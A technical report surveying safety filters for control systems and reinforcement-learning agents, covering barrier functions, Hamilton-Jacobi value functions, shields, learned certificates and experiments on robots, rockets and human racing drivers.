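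The set in the table's second row is control invariant, so it is the smallest control invariant set containing itself, but its tube is larger. Choi and colleagues prove that a robustly control invariant set with a smooth boundary must contain the tube if it contains C, but this need not hold when the boundary is not smooth.

### A barrier learned outside the tube

Choi and colleagues used supersolutions to train a neural network for the disc of radius 4. The certified set had to contain this disc and lie inside a disc of radius 9. The margin was small because any closed control invariant set containing the smaller disc must include the state of rest at p = 8.5.

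The network has two outputs, a(x) and b(x), and the barrier is Q = h_C + a². Since a² cannot be negative, Q is at least h_C whatever the network has learned. Training pushes Q towards h_X − b², where h_X is positive inside the larger disc, to keep Q from exceeding h_X. One further penalty applies wherever Q violates the barrier inequality, and another applies wherever, near the boundary, the best input cannot stop Q from decreasing.

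The neural network had three hidden layers of 512 units and trained for 10,000 rounds, each with 40,000 random states and 5,000 states near the boundary. With γ = 2, training took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card, and the final loss was 2.25 × 10⁻⁷. The learned set contained the tube and had a smooth boundary.

At one point on that boundary, however, the best possible rate of change of Q was −0.000207. Control invariance requires a rate of at least zero everywhere on the boundary, so the network's set narrowly fails the condition that would make it provably safe. The example also has only two state variables, few enough for a grid, and Choi and colleagues leave tests on larger systems to future work.

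### Choosing between the two approaches

Hirsch and colleagues characterize every continuous function that provides the barrier guarantee, but an engineer still has to find one. Choi and colleagues construct a safe set by enlarging a set in which the system should be able to operate. The resulting safe set is small rather than the largest possible, so a filter based on it may forbid many safe actions. Their method suits a machine that has a tested operating region but whose dynamics prevent it from staying there.

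The two theories also rest on different assumptions.

| | Viscosity barrier functions | Barriers from forward reachable tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | None | Worst case within known bounds |
| Boundary | May have corners | Must be smooth, with a nonzero gradient |
| Certified states | h > 0 | h ≥ 0, allowing an arbitrarily small overshoot for any finite time |

Choi and colleagues mention viscosity barrier functions as a possible way to remove their smoothness condition. Combining the two theories would require care at the boundary, because a disturbance that reacts to the control has an advantage there. In their 2026 work on level sets, Hirsch and colleagues illustrate this by changing their earlier example, in which a point drifted sideways at the rate u + d. In the variant, the point must hit the origin instead of avoiding it, and d can take any value between −1 and 1. The value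 of this game is zero, because the controller can bring the point arbitrarily close to the origin. But the disturbance can observe which way the controller first pushes, then push the same way at full strength until the end. The controller can no longer cancel the whole displacement, so the point misses the origin.

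## How a safety filter intervenes

At every moment, a safety filter uses one rule to determine which proposed actions to block and another to determine what to apply instead. Engineers often call a filter "minimal" without saying which rule they mean.

A filter is maximally permissive if it blocks an action only when no controller could guarantee safety afterwards. It is minimally invasive if it replaces a blocked action with the closest action it allows. A filter can have either property without the other.

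Suppose the cart is at p = 7 with v = 2, its controller holds each input for one second, and the agent requests u = 1. The cart can still stop in time after any input between −1 and about −0.44. A filter that passes all of these inputs and replaces any other with −1 is maximally permissive, but here it brakes more than twice as hard as necessary. Another filter might allow only inputs between −1 and −0.8 and replace the request with −0.8. This filter is minimally invasive, because −0.8 is the allowed input closest to the request, but it also blocks safe inputs such as −0.5.

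Borquez and colleagues describe any filter by two components that correspond to these decisions. The projection set contains the inputs that the filter may apply in the current state. The projection operator measures how far an input is from the agent's request, usually by the squared distance, and the filter applies the input in the set that is closest by this measure. Safety depends only on the set, so if every input in it is safe, the engineer can choose any operator.

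### Shields before and after the agent

Alshiekh and colleagues place a shield either before or after the agent. A preemptive shield, placed before the agent, gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. This is equivalent to deleting the unsafe actions from the agent's environment. The shield never replaces an action, so invasiveness is not an issue, but the agent must be able to choose from a list that changes at every step.

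A post-posed shield sits between the agent and the environment. It forwards the agent's safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. It also works with an agent that no longer learns and has no information about the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues say that both kinds of shield have "minimum interference", but they prove only permissiveness. Their post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary but fixed safe one. In the finite cart game at p = 5 and v = 2, accelerating is unsafe, while coasting and braking are both safe. The shield may replace every request to accelerate in this state with braking, even though coasting is closer to the requested action.

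Many finite games have no obvious measure of distance between actions. If a robot may not turn left, it is unclear whether stopping or turning right is the smaller change. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking of actions, which serves in place of a projection operator. The shield takes the first safe action in the ranking, and chooses an unranked one only if every ranked action is unsafe.

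If the agent is still learning, the engineer must also decide how to score a blocked action. One option is to penalize the agent for proposing it, which discourages unsafe proposals but does not guarantee that the final policy will stop making them. The other is to give the agent the reward for the replacement action. The agent may then keep proposing the unsafe action, because the shield always replaces it with a safe one. With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training.

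### Switching at the boundary

In continuous time, Borquez and colleagues use the value function V to find the largest possible projection set. If V > 0, every input is safe for an instant, because V changes continuously and cannot immediately drop below zero. If V = 0, only inputs that keep V from falling are safe, and if V < 0, no input is safe.

The least-restrictive filter described earlier applies the optimal safe control when V = 0. Borquez and colleagues also propose a smooth least-restrictive filter, which likewise intervenes only when V = 0 but applies the safe input closest to the requested one. In theory, this second filter is maximally permissive and minimally invasive.

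The two filters often apply the same input on the boundary. At p = 8 and v = 2, the cart's V changes at the rate −2(1 + u), so full braking is the only safe input and both filters apply it. More generally, wherever V < l, the variational inequality implies that even the best input can only keep V constant, so the safe inputs on the boundary are exactly the optimal ones. The smooth filter can choose between inputs there only if several are optimal, for example because one control has no effect on V, or if V = l. Numerical errors in V can also make the filters behave differently.

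The set is also slightly too large in some states because it depends only on the present rate of change. For example, it allows a cart at rest against the wall to accelerate. Barrier functions have the same problem in that state.

Real controllers update their inputs at intervals, so a filter that checks only the current value of V can react too late. At p = 7 and v = 2, V is 1, so the filter would allow u = 1. After one second the cart would be at p = 9.5 with a speed of 3, and a crash would be unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues instead check the next state, using a filter that passes u if V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance d and otherwise applies the optimal safe control. A simpler remedy is to switch when V falls to a small positive threshold.

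If the agent keeps pushing towards the boundary, the filter may switch rapidly between the agent's input and the safe control. Wabersich and colleagues point out that an idealized switch could change the input infinitely often in a finite time. They recommend applying the safe control for a short minimum period each time. The rapid switching continues if this period is too short, and the agent is rarely in control if it is too long.

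### The nearest input that satisfies the barrier inequality

A barrier filter usually starts to restrict the agent before the system reaches the boundary. Suppose the input enters the dynamics linearly, so that dx/dt = f₀(x) + G(x)u. The barrier inequality dh/dt ≥ −γh then becomes

a·u + b ≥ 0, with a = ∇h·G(x) and b = ∇h·f₀(x) + γh(x).

At each moment, the filter looks for the input u that minimizes |u − u_agent|² under this condition and the input limits. This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones quickly. If the request violates the inequality and the input limits play no role, the solution is

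u = u_agent − a(a·u_agent + b)/|a|².

For the cart with V as the barrier function, a = −v and b = γV − v. At p = 2 and v = 2, where V = 6, a decay rate of γ = 0.2 gives a = −2 and b = −0.8. A request for u = 1 makes the left side of the inequality −2.8, and the formula replaces the request with u = 1 − 1.4 = −0.4.

The cart's general limit is still u ≤ γV/v − 1. The next table shows how different filters handle the same request.

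| Filter | Inputs it allows at p = 2, v = 2 | Input applied when the agent asks for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at the boundary V = 0 | All | 1 |
| Shield from the finite game | −1, 0 and 1 | 1 |
| V as a barrier, γ = 1 | All | 1 |
| V as a barrier, γ = 0.5 | Up to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hand-made barrier (10 − p)/3 − v, γ = 1 | Up to 0 | 0 |
| V as a barrier, γ = 0.2 | Up to −0.4 | −0.4 |
| V may never fall | Only −1 | −1 |

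For γ = 1, the formula gives a limit of 2, which is above the largest possible input, so the filter allows everything.

The requested full acceleration is safe, because the cart could accelerate for another 1.16 time units and still stop before the wall. But with γ = 0.2, the barrier filter makes it brake. The filter is minimally invasive, because −0.4 is the closest input to the request that satisfies the inequality, but it is far from maximally permissive. The CBVF for γ = 0.2 is even stricter and allows only full braking here.

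The hand-made barrier is stricter than V at the same decay rate. With γ = 1, it rules out any acceleration, partly because it reserves more track than the cart needs. A filter can therefore block safe actions because its certified set is small or because its decay rate is low, and enlarging the set does not fix the second problem.

Borquez and colleagues call the filter that uses V in this way smooth blending. Since a differentiable V satisfies the barrier inequality for every γ, an engineer can adjust γ at runtime without recomputing V. As γ grows, the filter approaches the smooth least-restrictive filter. As γ approaches zero, the filter stops allowing V to decrease and behaves like the optimal safe control.

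### Tests on a blimp, a wheeled robot and a rocket

Borquez and colleagues compared the filters in a simulation of a blimp that flew at 2 metres per second among spherical obstacles, in gusts of up to 0.5 metres per second. The blimp's own controller steered straight for a goal and ignored the obstacles. The researchers measured the distance to the obstacles, the value of the cost function for the flight, the computing time, and the energy and jerkiness of the control signal.

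Both filters that intervene only at the boundary let the blimp cut slightly into the obstacles, because of the finite grid and time step. The least-restrictive filter was the fastest to compute but used the most energy and produced a jerky control signal. Its smooth version reduced both problems. Smooth blending kept the blimp clear of the obstacles. The blimp passed close to them with γ = 4 and took a long, winding route with γ = 0.75. A filter with a hand-made barrier behaved much like smooth blending with γ = 4, but performed somewhat worse because its safe set was smaller.

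In a test with a real wheeled robot, Borquez and colleagues made the two boundary filters switch at V = 0.05 instead of zero, and neither let the robot hit anything. Smooth blending with γ = 0.5 kept the robot farthest from the obstacles but used more energy and gave a jerkier signal than blending with γ = 2, so intervening earlier is not always smoother. The researchers recommend smooth blending with a large γ, which needs little tuning and leaves some margin for delays. This filter must solve an optimization problem at every step, but the resulting delay was too short to affect the robot.

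Filters that use the gradient of V also need a rule for kinks. Borquez and colleagues simulated a car driving straight at an obstacle, where V has the same kind of kink as in the earlier boat example. The car stayed safe when the filter used the gradient from either side, but using either gradient does not work at every kink.

### The smallest change now and the least interference overall

All these filters choose an input for the present moment only. A small correction now can make a large one necessary later, so a filter that always makes the smallest change may interfere more than necessary overall.

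Suppose the cart starts at p = 2 and v = 2, and the agent requests full acceleration for three time units and then full braking. The boundary switch lets the cart accelerate for 1.16 time units, until it reaches p = 5 and v = 3.16. The filter then has to brake fully for the remaining 1.84 time units. During that time the applied input is 2 below the requested one, so the total deviation, the size of the change added up over time, is 3.68.

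A filter given the agent's requests in advance would brake fully for the first 1.21 time units and then let the agent accelerate. The cart would still stop exactly at the wall once the agent braked, but the total deviation would be only 2.43. Early braking helps more than late braking because it slows the cart for the rest of the period, so the cart uses less track.

Using V as a barrier spreads the interference over time but doesn't reduce it much, because the filter still reacts to each request separately. With γ = 0.5, the total deviation is about 3.63.

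Wabersich and colleagues define an ideal filter as one that keeps the system safe while minimizing the total deviation from the requested inputs. They compared it with practical filters on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 0.3 radians of upright. For the first six seconds, the requested torque alternated between the largest values in each direction, then a stabilizing controller took over. The ideal filter overrode the requests for the first 1.8 seconds and left them unchanged for the rest of the ten-second run.

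The practical filters used a boundary switch, a barrier function or short-term prediction. All of them interfered much more than the ideal filter, and the differences among them were small by comparison. Filters with larger safe sets generally changed the input less.

The ideal filter usually cannot run on a real machine, because it needs all the agent's future requests in advance. Comparing a real filter with it shows how much is lost by reacting only to the present. The rocket-landing simulation by Borquez and colleagues showed the same effect. The filter had to bring the rocket to a landing pad within one second. The total cost of the landing fell as γ increased to about 1, then rose slightly. With a large γ, the rocket followed its own controller until it could barely reach the pad, and then needed a correction that added heavily to the total cost.

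Another remedy is to change the agent instead of the filter. Hsu and colleagues describe planners that account for the filter and avoid triggering it. In one experiment, a self-driving car using such a planner swerved gently when another car edged towards it.

### What makes a filter safe

Hsu and colleagues prove two general results about filters. The first is that a perfect filter exists. For each state x, let Uₛ(x) be the set of actions that keep the next state in the maximal safe set, whatever the disturbance. The filter leaves the agent's action unchanged if it is in Uₛ(x), and otherwise replaces it with an action from Uₛ(x) if there is one. If the system starts in the maximal safe set, the filter keeps it safe.

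An agent behind this filter can provably perform as well as the best agent designed with safety in mind. The best safe agent proposes only actions in Uₛ(x), so the filter never changes them. Any other agent behind the filter also ends up taking only safe actions, so it can't do better. An engineer can therefore design the filter without considering the task, and the agent without considering safety.

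The proposition requires the filter to be maximally permissive but not minimally invasive. The filter may replace an unsafe action with any safe one, because the best agent never triggers a replacement.

The second result, which Hsu and colleagues call the universal safety filter theorem, also covers filters with smaller safe sets. They break a filter down into three parts:

- A fallback policy is a way of controlling the system that is meant to keep it safe, such as full braking.
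- A monitor gives each proposed action a score. A score of zero or more must mean that the system has not failed and that the fallback policy can keep it safe after this action, whatever the disturbance.
- An intervention scheme chooses the action that the filter applies. Whenever the fallback's own action passes the monitor, the action that the scheme chooses must pass too.

By the theorem, if the fallback's action passes the monitor at the start, the filtered system stays safe forever, whatever the agent proposes. After each permitted action, the fallback can still keep the system safe, so the same argument applies at the next step. The fallback must remain available, even if the filter never uses it.

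The definitions leave a small gap in this argument. A cautious monitor might reject the fallback in the next state even though it is safe there, and the definitions would then not constrain what the intervention scheme does. The induction works if the monitor always accepts the fallback when it is safe, or if the filter applies the fallback whenever the monitor cannot confirm safety. The filters that Hsu and colleagues analyse meet one of these conditions.

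For the boundary switch, the fallback is the optimal safe control, and the monitor's score is the worst value of V at the next state. For a barrier filter, the fallback is the input that makes h rise fastest, and an action passes if h ≥ 0 and the barrier inequality holds. If the controller updates every Δt, the proof requires γΔt < 1. Then h cannot fall by more than its present value in one step if its rate of change stays constant during the step.

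The theorem also applies when the system has incomplete information. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot exploring an unmapped space. The filter rejects any move that would leave the robot unable to brake to a stop within the area its sensors have already found to be free. Discovering more free space can only make stopping easier, so the fallback remains available.

### Training an agent behind a filter

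*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves that a perfect filter need not limit how well an agent can eventually perform. Many researchers have assumed that filters impose such a limit because they prevent the agent from exploring freely.

They compare two problems. In one, the agent must earn as much reward as possible on average, with zero probability of ever failing. In the other, the agent has no safety requirement, but a perfect filter is part of its environment and may change its actions. The reward and the next state depend on the action that the filter applies. This matches Alshiekh and colleagues' option of giving the agent the reward for the replacement action.

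According to the theorem, training behind the filter is always safe, and a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type, with bounded rewards that are discounted over time, also converges behind the filter. The theorem also shows that if the trained policy comes within ε of the best possible return behind the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy can earn.

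The proof assumes that the rewards are bounded, that the environment and filter don't change over time, and that each training run starts in the maximal safe set. Most importantly, it assumes a perfect filter. If the cart's filter used the more cautious set, which requires a stop by p = 8, the agent could never earn a reward at p = 9. The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. Two perfect filters with different replacements allow the same best return, but the agent may learn more slowly with one than with the other.

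Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of problems for safe reinforcement learning. The car had to reach a goal while avoiding pillars and walls in one task, and drive quickly around a circle without hitting the surrounding walls in the other. They trained a fallback policy and a value function in advance and built two filters from them. One checked the learned value of each state. The other simulated the fallback after each proposed action and allowed the action only if the simulated car stopped safely.

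Over five training runs per task, the filter that simulated the fallback allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some because its value function was approximate, but it allowed fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter. One limits the expected number of violations, and the other ends an episode after a violation.

On the goal task, agents trained behind either filter earned about as much reward as the agent whose episodes ended after a violation. The method that limits expected violations took much longer to reach that level. On the circle task, the agent behind the simulation-based filter learned fastest and earned the most reward. Fast driving around the circle often leads into the walls, so the filter probably kept the agent from wasting time on crashes.

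These experiments support the practical method but are not a strict test of the theorem, because neither filter was perfect. The theorem also does not predict that a filtered agent will get more reward than an unfiltered one. That advantage must come from the learning process, since a filter can only remove options.

### Late and early help for racing drivers

When a person is in control, how the filter intervenes matters even if every version is equally safe. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) tested this with 83 drivers in a realistic racing simulator. The drivers raced a BMW around the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a slower car. Leaving the track or hitting the other car counted as a failure.

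The simulator's equations of motion were not available, so the filter could not compute the barrier inequality directly. Oh and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate

Q(x, u) = min{l(x), V(f(x, u))},

which is the smallest margin if the driver takes action u now and the best possible actions afterwards. V(x) is the largest value of Q(x, u) over all actions. The smooth filter looks for an action close to the driver's that satisfies

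Q(x, u) ≥ κV(x),

where κ is at least 0 and less than 1. They call this condition a state–action barrier function and write γ for κ. Its effect is the reverse of the decay rate in this report, because a larger κ is stricter.

Since l is never smaller than V, the condition holds in a safe state exactly when the value after the step is at least κV(x). This is a discrete-time barrier inequality in which V may lose at most a fraction 1 − κ of its value per step. Some action always satisfies it in a safe state, because the best action has Q(x, u) = V(x). The filter needs only the network for Q, not a model of the car. The proof assumes that Q is exact, so with a trained network the guarantee depends on how accurately the network estimates Q.

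For the cart at p = 2 and v = 2 with steps of one second, κ = 0.7 requires V to be at least 4.2 after the step, so the filter allows inputs up to about −0.08. With κ = 0 it allows every input.

Oh and colleagues compared the smooth filter, with κ = 0.7, to a last-moment filter that used the same network. The last-moment filter did not intervene until V reached zero, then gave full control to the trained fallback policy. One group of 29 drivers used the smooth filter, another 29 used the last-moment filter, and 25 had no assistance. The groups had similar driving experience.

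Each driver drove for five minutes without assistance, then ten minutes with the filter assigned to their group, then another five minutes without assistance. Before the second session, all drivers heard only that an AI might help them. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of any correction.

| Measure during the second session | Smooth filter | Last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
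| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The smooth filter intervened more often than the last-moment filter but changed the drivers' inputs less. Its users reported a stronger sense of control and a smoother ride, and measurements of the car's motion also showed less jerk. The study found no significant difference in sense of control or smoothness between the smooth filter and driving without assistance. Drivers with the smooth filter were more satisfied than those with the last-moment filter and those without assistance.

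The smooth filter also reduced failures significantly compared with no assistance, mainly by keeping cars on the track. It had slightly fewer failures than the last-moment filter, but neither this difference nor the differences in collisions were significant. The training did not treat the other car as an adversary, because an opponent that may swerve at any moment would make overtaking impossible. The filter therefore offered no worst-case protection against collisions.

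The smooth filter both acted earlier and stayed closer to the drivers' inputs, so the study does not show which difference explains why they preferred it. Separating these effects would require a third group with κ = 0, whose filter would intervene as late as possible and then make the smallest sufficient change.

Oh and colleagues tested κ = 0 and nine larger values with an automated driver. As κ increased, the ride became smoother but the corrections became larger. A value of 0.7 scored best on a weighted combination of smoothness and correction size. Because the driver was automated, the test could not measure whether people would feel in control and does not settle what they would prefer.

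The smooth filter was also not strictly minimally invasive, because it considered only 2,000 actions on the line between the driver's action and the fallback's. When Oh and colleagues let it search all combinations of steering, throttle and brake, it found smaller changes but exploited errors in the network, which made it less safe.

Neither filter made a significant difference to lap times. In the last session, when no one had assistance, both groups that had used a filter got slower, while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences were not significant either, but they suggest that drivers may come to rely on a filter and learn less about where to brake.

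## Certificates that are approximated, learned or updated

The theorems so far assume an exact certificate, but computing one on a grid or with a neural network gives only an approximation, and engineers revise their models as data comes in. Approximation can cause two kinds of error, which harm different filters. The certificate can mark a losing state as safe, or it can have nearly the right values but the wrong slopes, so that a filter picks the wrong action.

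### Wrong sets and wrong slopes

Suppose a learned value function for the cart overstates V by 0.3 everywhere. Its slopes are exactly right, so a filter that switches when the learned value reaches zero applies the correct action, full braking, but too late. At a speed of 2, the cart coasts to p = 8.3 before the filter brakes. The cart needs two units of track to stop and has only 1.7, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.77. Subtracting 0.3 from the learned function corrects the error.

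Suppose the learned function is V + 0.05·sin(20πv). Its error never exceeds 0.05 and is zero at v = 2, but the ripple changes the slope in v there from −2 to about +1.14. At p = 8 and v = 2, the filter switches at the right moment but then accelerates the cart, because the learned value increases with speed there. The slope changes sign at a speed of about 2.01, so the filter holds the cart near that speed until it hits the wall.

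A boundary switch with a fallback fixed in advance, such as full braking, can avoid this error because it uses only the sign of V. A barrier filter uses the slopes in every state. At p = 2 and v = 2 with γ = 0.2, the true V requires u ≤ −0.4, while the rippled function requires u ≥ 0.7. At p = 8 and v = 2, no input satisfies the inequality for the rippled function.

Filters that compare values at the next state do not need slopes. With steps of one second, accelerating from p = 5 and v = 2 leads to a state where V = −2, and an error of 0.05 is too small to change its sign. But with steps of 0.01 seconds, V changes by less than the ripple does, and acceleration again looks better than braking.

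### Neural value functions

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network N and writes the value function as

V(x, t) = l(x) − t·N(x, t).

At t = 0 this equals l, as it should. For any other state and time, one can insert the network's own derivatives into the variational inequality and compute

r = min{ l − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) }.

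This residual r is zero for the true value function. Training draws random states and times and adjusts the network to bring r closer to zero on average. It begins near time 0, where the value is known, and gradually moves backwards in time, so it needs no solved examples.

Borquez and colleagues used this method for their simulated rocket, which has six state variables. Their network had three hidden layers of 512 neurons and about 530,000 parameters. Training for 20,000 rounds took about two hours on one graphics card. The six-variable grid in the earlier table took 24 hours, but it was for a different system.

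A lower bound on the residual r at every state would guarantee a safety margin. If r is never below −ε, the controller can keep the learned value from falling faster than ε per unit of time, and l is never more than ε below the learned value. Over a horizon of length T, the controller can therefore guarantee a margin of at least V − ε(1 + T).

Training lowers only the average residual at the sampled states, so the residual can remain large elsewhere. For example, the zigzag functions in the section on viscosity solutions satisfy their equation everywhere except at the kinks. A smoothed zigzag therefore has a large residual only in thin strips around the kinks, which random samples may miss.

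Networks also smooth out the kinks in the true V. Borquez and colleagues found that, for a car driving straight at an obstacle, this smoothing made the network's unsafe region enclose the one computed on a grid. The error was conservative in that case, but the training does not ensure that it always will be.

### What a statistical bound proves

Borquez and colleagues checked the rocket's network with scenario optimization, which uses random tests to bound the error with high confidence. In a simple version for a safety problem, an engineer draws N random states, simulates the learned controller from each, and records how far the learned value exceeds the margin actually achieved. The largest excess is δ. The chance that all N draws miss the worst fraction ε of the states is (1 − ε)^N. With N = 6,900 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.001. So, with 99.9% confidence, the learned value minus δ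 is too high at no more than 0.1% of states.

The bound does not show where those states are. For the cart, with positions from 0 to 10 and speeds from 0 to 3, 0.1% of the area is 0.03. A strip 0.01 wide just beyond the stopping parabola has this area. If the filter marks that strip as safe, then whenever the agent keeps driving towards the wall, the filter brakes 0.01 units too late and the cart hits the wall at a speed of about 0.14. The share of failed runs can be far larger than the share of wrong states, because a filter steers systems along the boundary of the safe set, where errors matter most.

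The bound also holds only for the simulated model, the horizon and the distribution from which the engineer drew the states. If the system has disturbances, each simulation needs a particular disturbance signal, and the simulations may never include the worst one. A proof based on a control invariant set covers every run because invariance holds for every state in the set.

### Sampling near the boundary

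More of the training data can come from states near the boundary. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) looks for trajectories that touch the edge of the constraint set without crossing it. Such a trajectory must move parallel to the edge where it touches. Pontryagin's principle, a standard condition for optimal trajectories, then determines the control that led there, so a computer can trace the trajectory backwards.

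For the cart, moving parallel to the edge means touching the wall at zero speed. The principle requires full braking until then, and tracing the motion backwards from that point gives the stopping parabola p = 10 − v²/2.

Dallas and colleagues trained a CBVF for a racing car with eight state variables on an oval track. They drew 40% of the samples from inside the safe set and 60% from boundary trajectories. They trained comparison networks on samples spread uniformly around the boundary, with four training runs for each setting. After 30,000 rounds, networks with two hidden layers failed 30% of the time with boundary trajectories and 66% with uniform samples. For networks with three layers, the rates were 45% and 50%. With longer training, the gap narrowed and the failure rate fell to 8%.

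They also measured the overlap between the learned safe set and a reference set, as the area of the intersection divided by the area of the union. For the smaller network after 30,000 rounds, the overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.70. Nobody can compute the exact set for this car, so the reference set came from a larger network trained for 300,000 rounds and is itself only an approximation. In one comparison, uniform sampling produced a safe set that was clearly too large.

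In a test with a real car, the filter slowed the car from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second before the bends, and the car stayed on the track. Each computation took about 3 milliseconds. The test shows that the filter can anticipate a bend in practice, but even the best networks had a failure rate of 8%, which is far from a proof of safety.

### Learning without equations

DeepReach needs the equations of motion to compute its residual, but the method in *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) needs only a simulator that returns the next state. The paper extends the state–action barrier from the racing study to tasks in which a robot must reach a target safely and then stay there. One network learns the value of staying safely inside the target, and a second learns the value of reaching the states where the first value is non-negative. A third kind of network, the adversary, learns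 which disturbance is worst for each action.

If the values are exact, the filter provably keeps the task achievable from almost every state where it is achievable. Oh and colleagues state that this guarantee does not automatically extend to learned values. If the adversary's network misses the worst disturbance, the estimated value of an action is too high. Errors in the first value also carry over to the second, because the second uses the first to define the target.

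In 1,000 simulated runs per filter, a four-legged robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap while the learned adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons. With the full filter, the robot crossed, landed and stayed safe in 86.9% of runs. A filter that only avoided failure almost never let the robot cross and succeeded in 0.7%. A filter that included reaching the far side, but not staying safe there, succeeded in 63.3%. The comparison supports the design of the task, but 13.1% of runs with the full filter still failed. Some of those failed runs may have started from states where no controller could succeed.

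### Repairing a candidate barrier

A low-dimensional certificate that is only roughly right can be a starting point for an exact computation. In *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Sander Tonkens and Sylvia Herbert start the solver from a candidate barrier function h instead of the constraint function l. The solver still uses l to check for failures along the way. Without disturbances, the value after a horizon of length T is

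B(x) = max over u(·) of min{ smallest l(x(s)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ T, h(x(T)) }.

The value is non-negative at the states from which the controller can avoid failure for time T and end in the candidate's set. It can rise as well as fall, so the solver may no longer keep the smaller of the old and new values at each step.

In the finite cart game, for example, if the candidate's set contains only the 21 states where the cart is at rest, each round adds the states from which the cart can reach the current set in one step.

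| Round | States marked safe, starting from the constraint set | States marked safe, starting from carts at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 21 |
| 1 | 75 | 41 |
| 2 | 71 | 58 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 |

Both computations end with the winning region, but only the second can stop early without marking a losing state as safe. In general, if the candidate's set lies inside the maximal safe set, the set stays inside it after every round. If the candidate's set is also control invariant, each round may add states but never removes them, and every intermediate set is a valid certificate.

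Tonkens and Herbert also state that an unsafe candidate never becomes less safe from one round to the next, but this is not true in general. Suppose an object drifts towards a wall at x = 10 at speed 1 and nothing can stop it, so every state is losing. If the candidate marks only the states between 4 and 5 as safe, then after two time units the computation instead marks the states between 2 and 3 as safe, which the candidate had correctly excluded.

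Once the computation converges, the result is valid even if the candidate was unsafe, provided the model and disturbance bounds are correct. On a grid, it is valid only up to numerical error. The converged set may still be smaller than the maximal safe set. At the junction with two parking places, for example, a computation that starts from a candidate covering only one place never adds the other. In Tonkens and Herbert's simulations, however, the method always recovered the maximal safe set or a close inner approximation.

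In one simulation, a cruise control system had to keep its distance from a slower car. The candidate left out friction, which helps the car slow down, so it was safe but more restrictive than necessary. After refinement, the filter let the car hold its desired speed for longer. For a quadrotor, a hand-designed candidate led to crashes in some tasks and kept the vehicle from a safe goal in others, and refinement fixed both problems. The method still uses a grid, so Tonkens and Herbert recommend it for at most six state variables.

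### Errors from solving a system in parts

To get around this limit, engineers sometimes split a large system into smaller ones and solve each separately. If the system must avoid two kinds of failure, they compute a value function for each part and take the smaller of the two values. The result can be higher than the true value, because the parts may need different actions at the same moment.

The balloon in the V-shaped valley is an extreme case. It can avoid either slope if the other is ignored, so solving a separate problem for each slope marks every state above both as safe, although the balloon always hits the ground.

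*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, by He, Mariappan and colleagues, uses the term "leaking corners" for states where decomposition gives wrong values. The algorithm finds these states by comparing the subsystems' values. If one value is much lower, the controller can attend to that subsystem first without the other's value becoming the lower one. Errors occur where the values are close, so the algorithm recomputes those states with the full system. Whenever a value changes, it also recomputes the neighbouring states.

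The method was tested on a point that moves in the plane with limited total speed and must reach a square. Either coordinate can change at full speed, but not both at once. On a grid of 101 × 101 points, solving the parts separately for ten time steps produced 1,344 wrong values. The comparison found only 1,001 suspicious points, but spreading the corrections to neighbours removed all the errors. The whole calculation took 0.165 seconds, compared with 0.336 seconds for solving the full system directly.

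For a quadrotor with six variables and 21 grid points per variable, decomposition produced 3.9 million wrong values in a single 0.02-second step, about 4.5% of the grid. Correcting them all took 47 of the 50 seconds of computation. Decomposition with correction saves time, but its memory use still grows exponentially with the number of variables because the correction works on the full grid.

### A model that is still being learned

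Even an exactly computed certificate depends on the accuracy of its model. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach that treats model error as part of the disturbance and assumes that the total stays within a known set. The engineer can shrink this set as data accumulates.

Shrinking the disturbance set never invalidates a certificate. Saoud and Arcak's result from the first section establishes this for control invariant sets. A barrier inequality that holds for every disturbance in a large set also holds for every disturbance in a smaller set contained in it, and a value function never falls when the adversary has fewer options. The maximal safe set therefore grows as the uncertainty shrinks, so an old certificate becomes more cautious than necessary.

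Suppose the cart's engineer at first knows only that outside pushes stay below 0.5. Braking is then guaranteed to give a deceleration of at least 0.5, so at a speed of 2 the cart must start braking by p = 6. If measurements lower the bound to 0.2, it can start braking as late as p = 7.5. But if the true push is 0.3, a cart that starts braking at p = 7.5 hits the wall at a speed of about 0.71. A winning region, a value function and a barrier function computed for the bound of 0.2 all lose their guarantee when that bound is wrong. Individual states may still be safe, but the certificate no longer shows which ones.

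The reliability of the bounds depends on how the model was learned. According to Schoellig and colleagues, fitting a linear model can give bounds on its coefficients that support worst-case guarantees. Gaussian processes, which predict a function together with its uncertainty, typically give bounds that hold with some probability. Bayesian linear regression can be overconfident if the engineer chose the wrong kinds of terms for the model. Reinforcement learning without a model gives no guarantee of its own.

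Probabilistic bounds also weaken with repeated updates. If an engineer replaces the bounds ten times and each new set contains the truth with probability 99%, the probability that all ten sets contain it may be as low as 90%.

### Shields learned from experience

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that starts without a model. During training, an algorithm builds an automaton from the agent's recorded actions and observations. It merges states that appear to behave alike, so the shield can block an action that resembles a previous mistake. To avoid false matches early on, it merges two states only if a sufficiently long sequence of events supports the match. The algorithm then solves a safety game on this automaton and regularly updates the shield.

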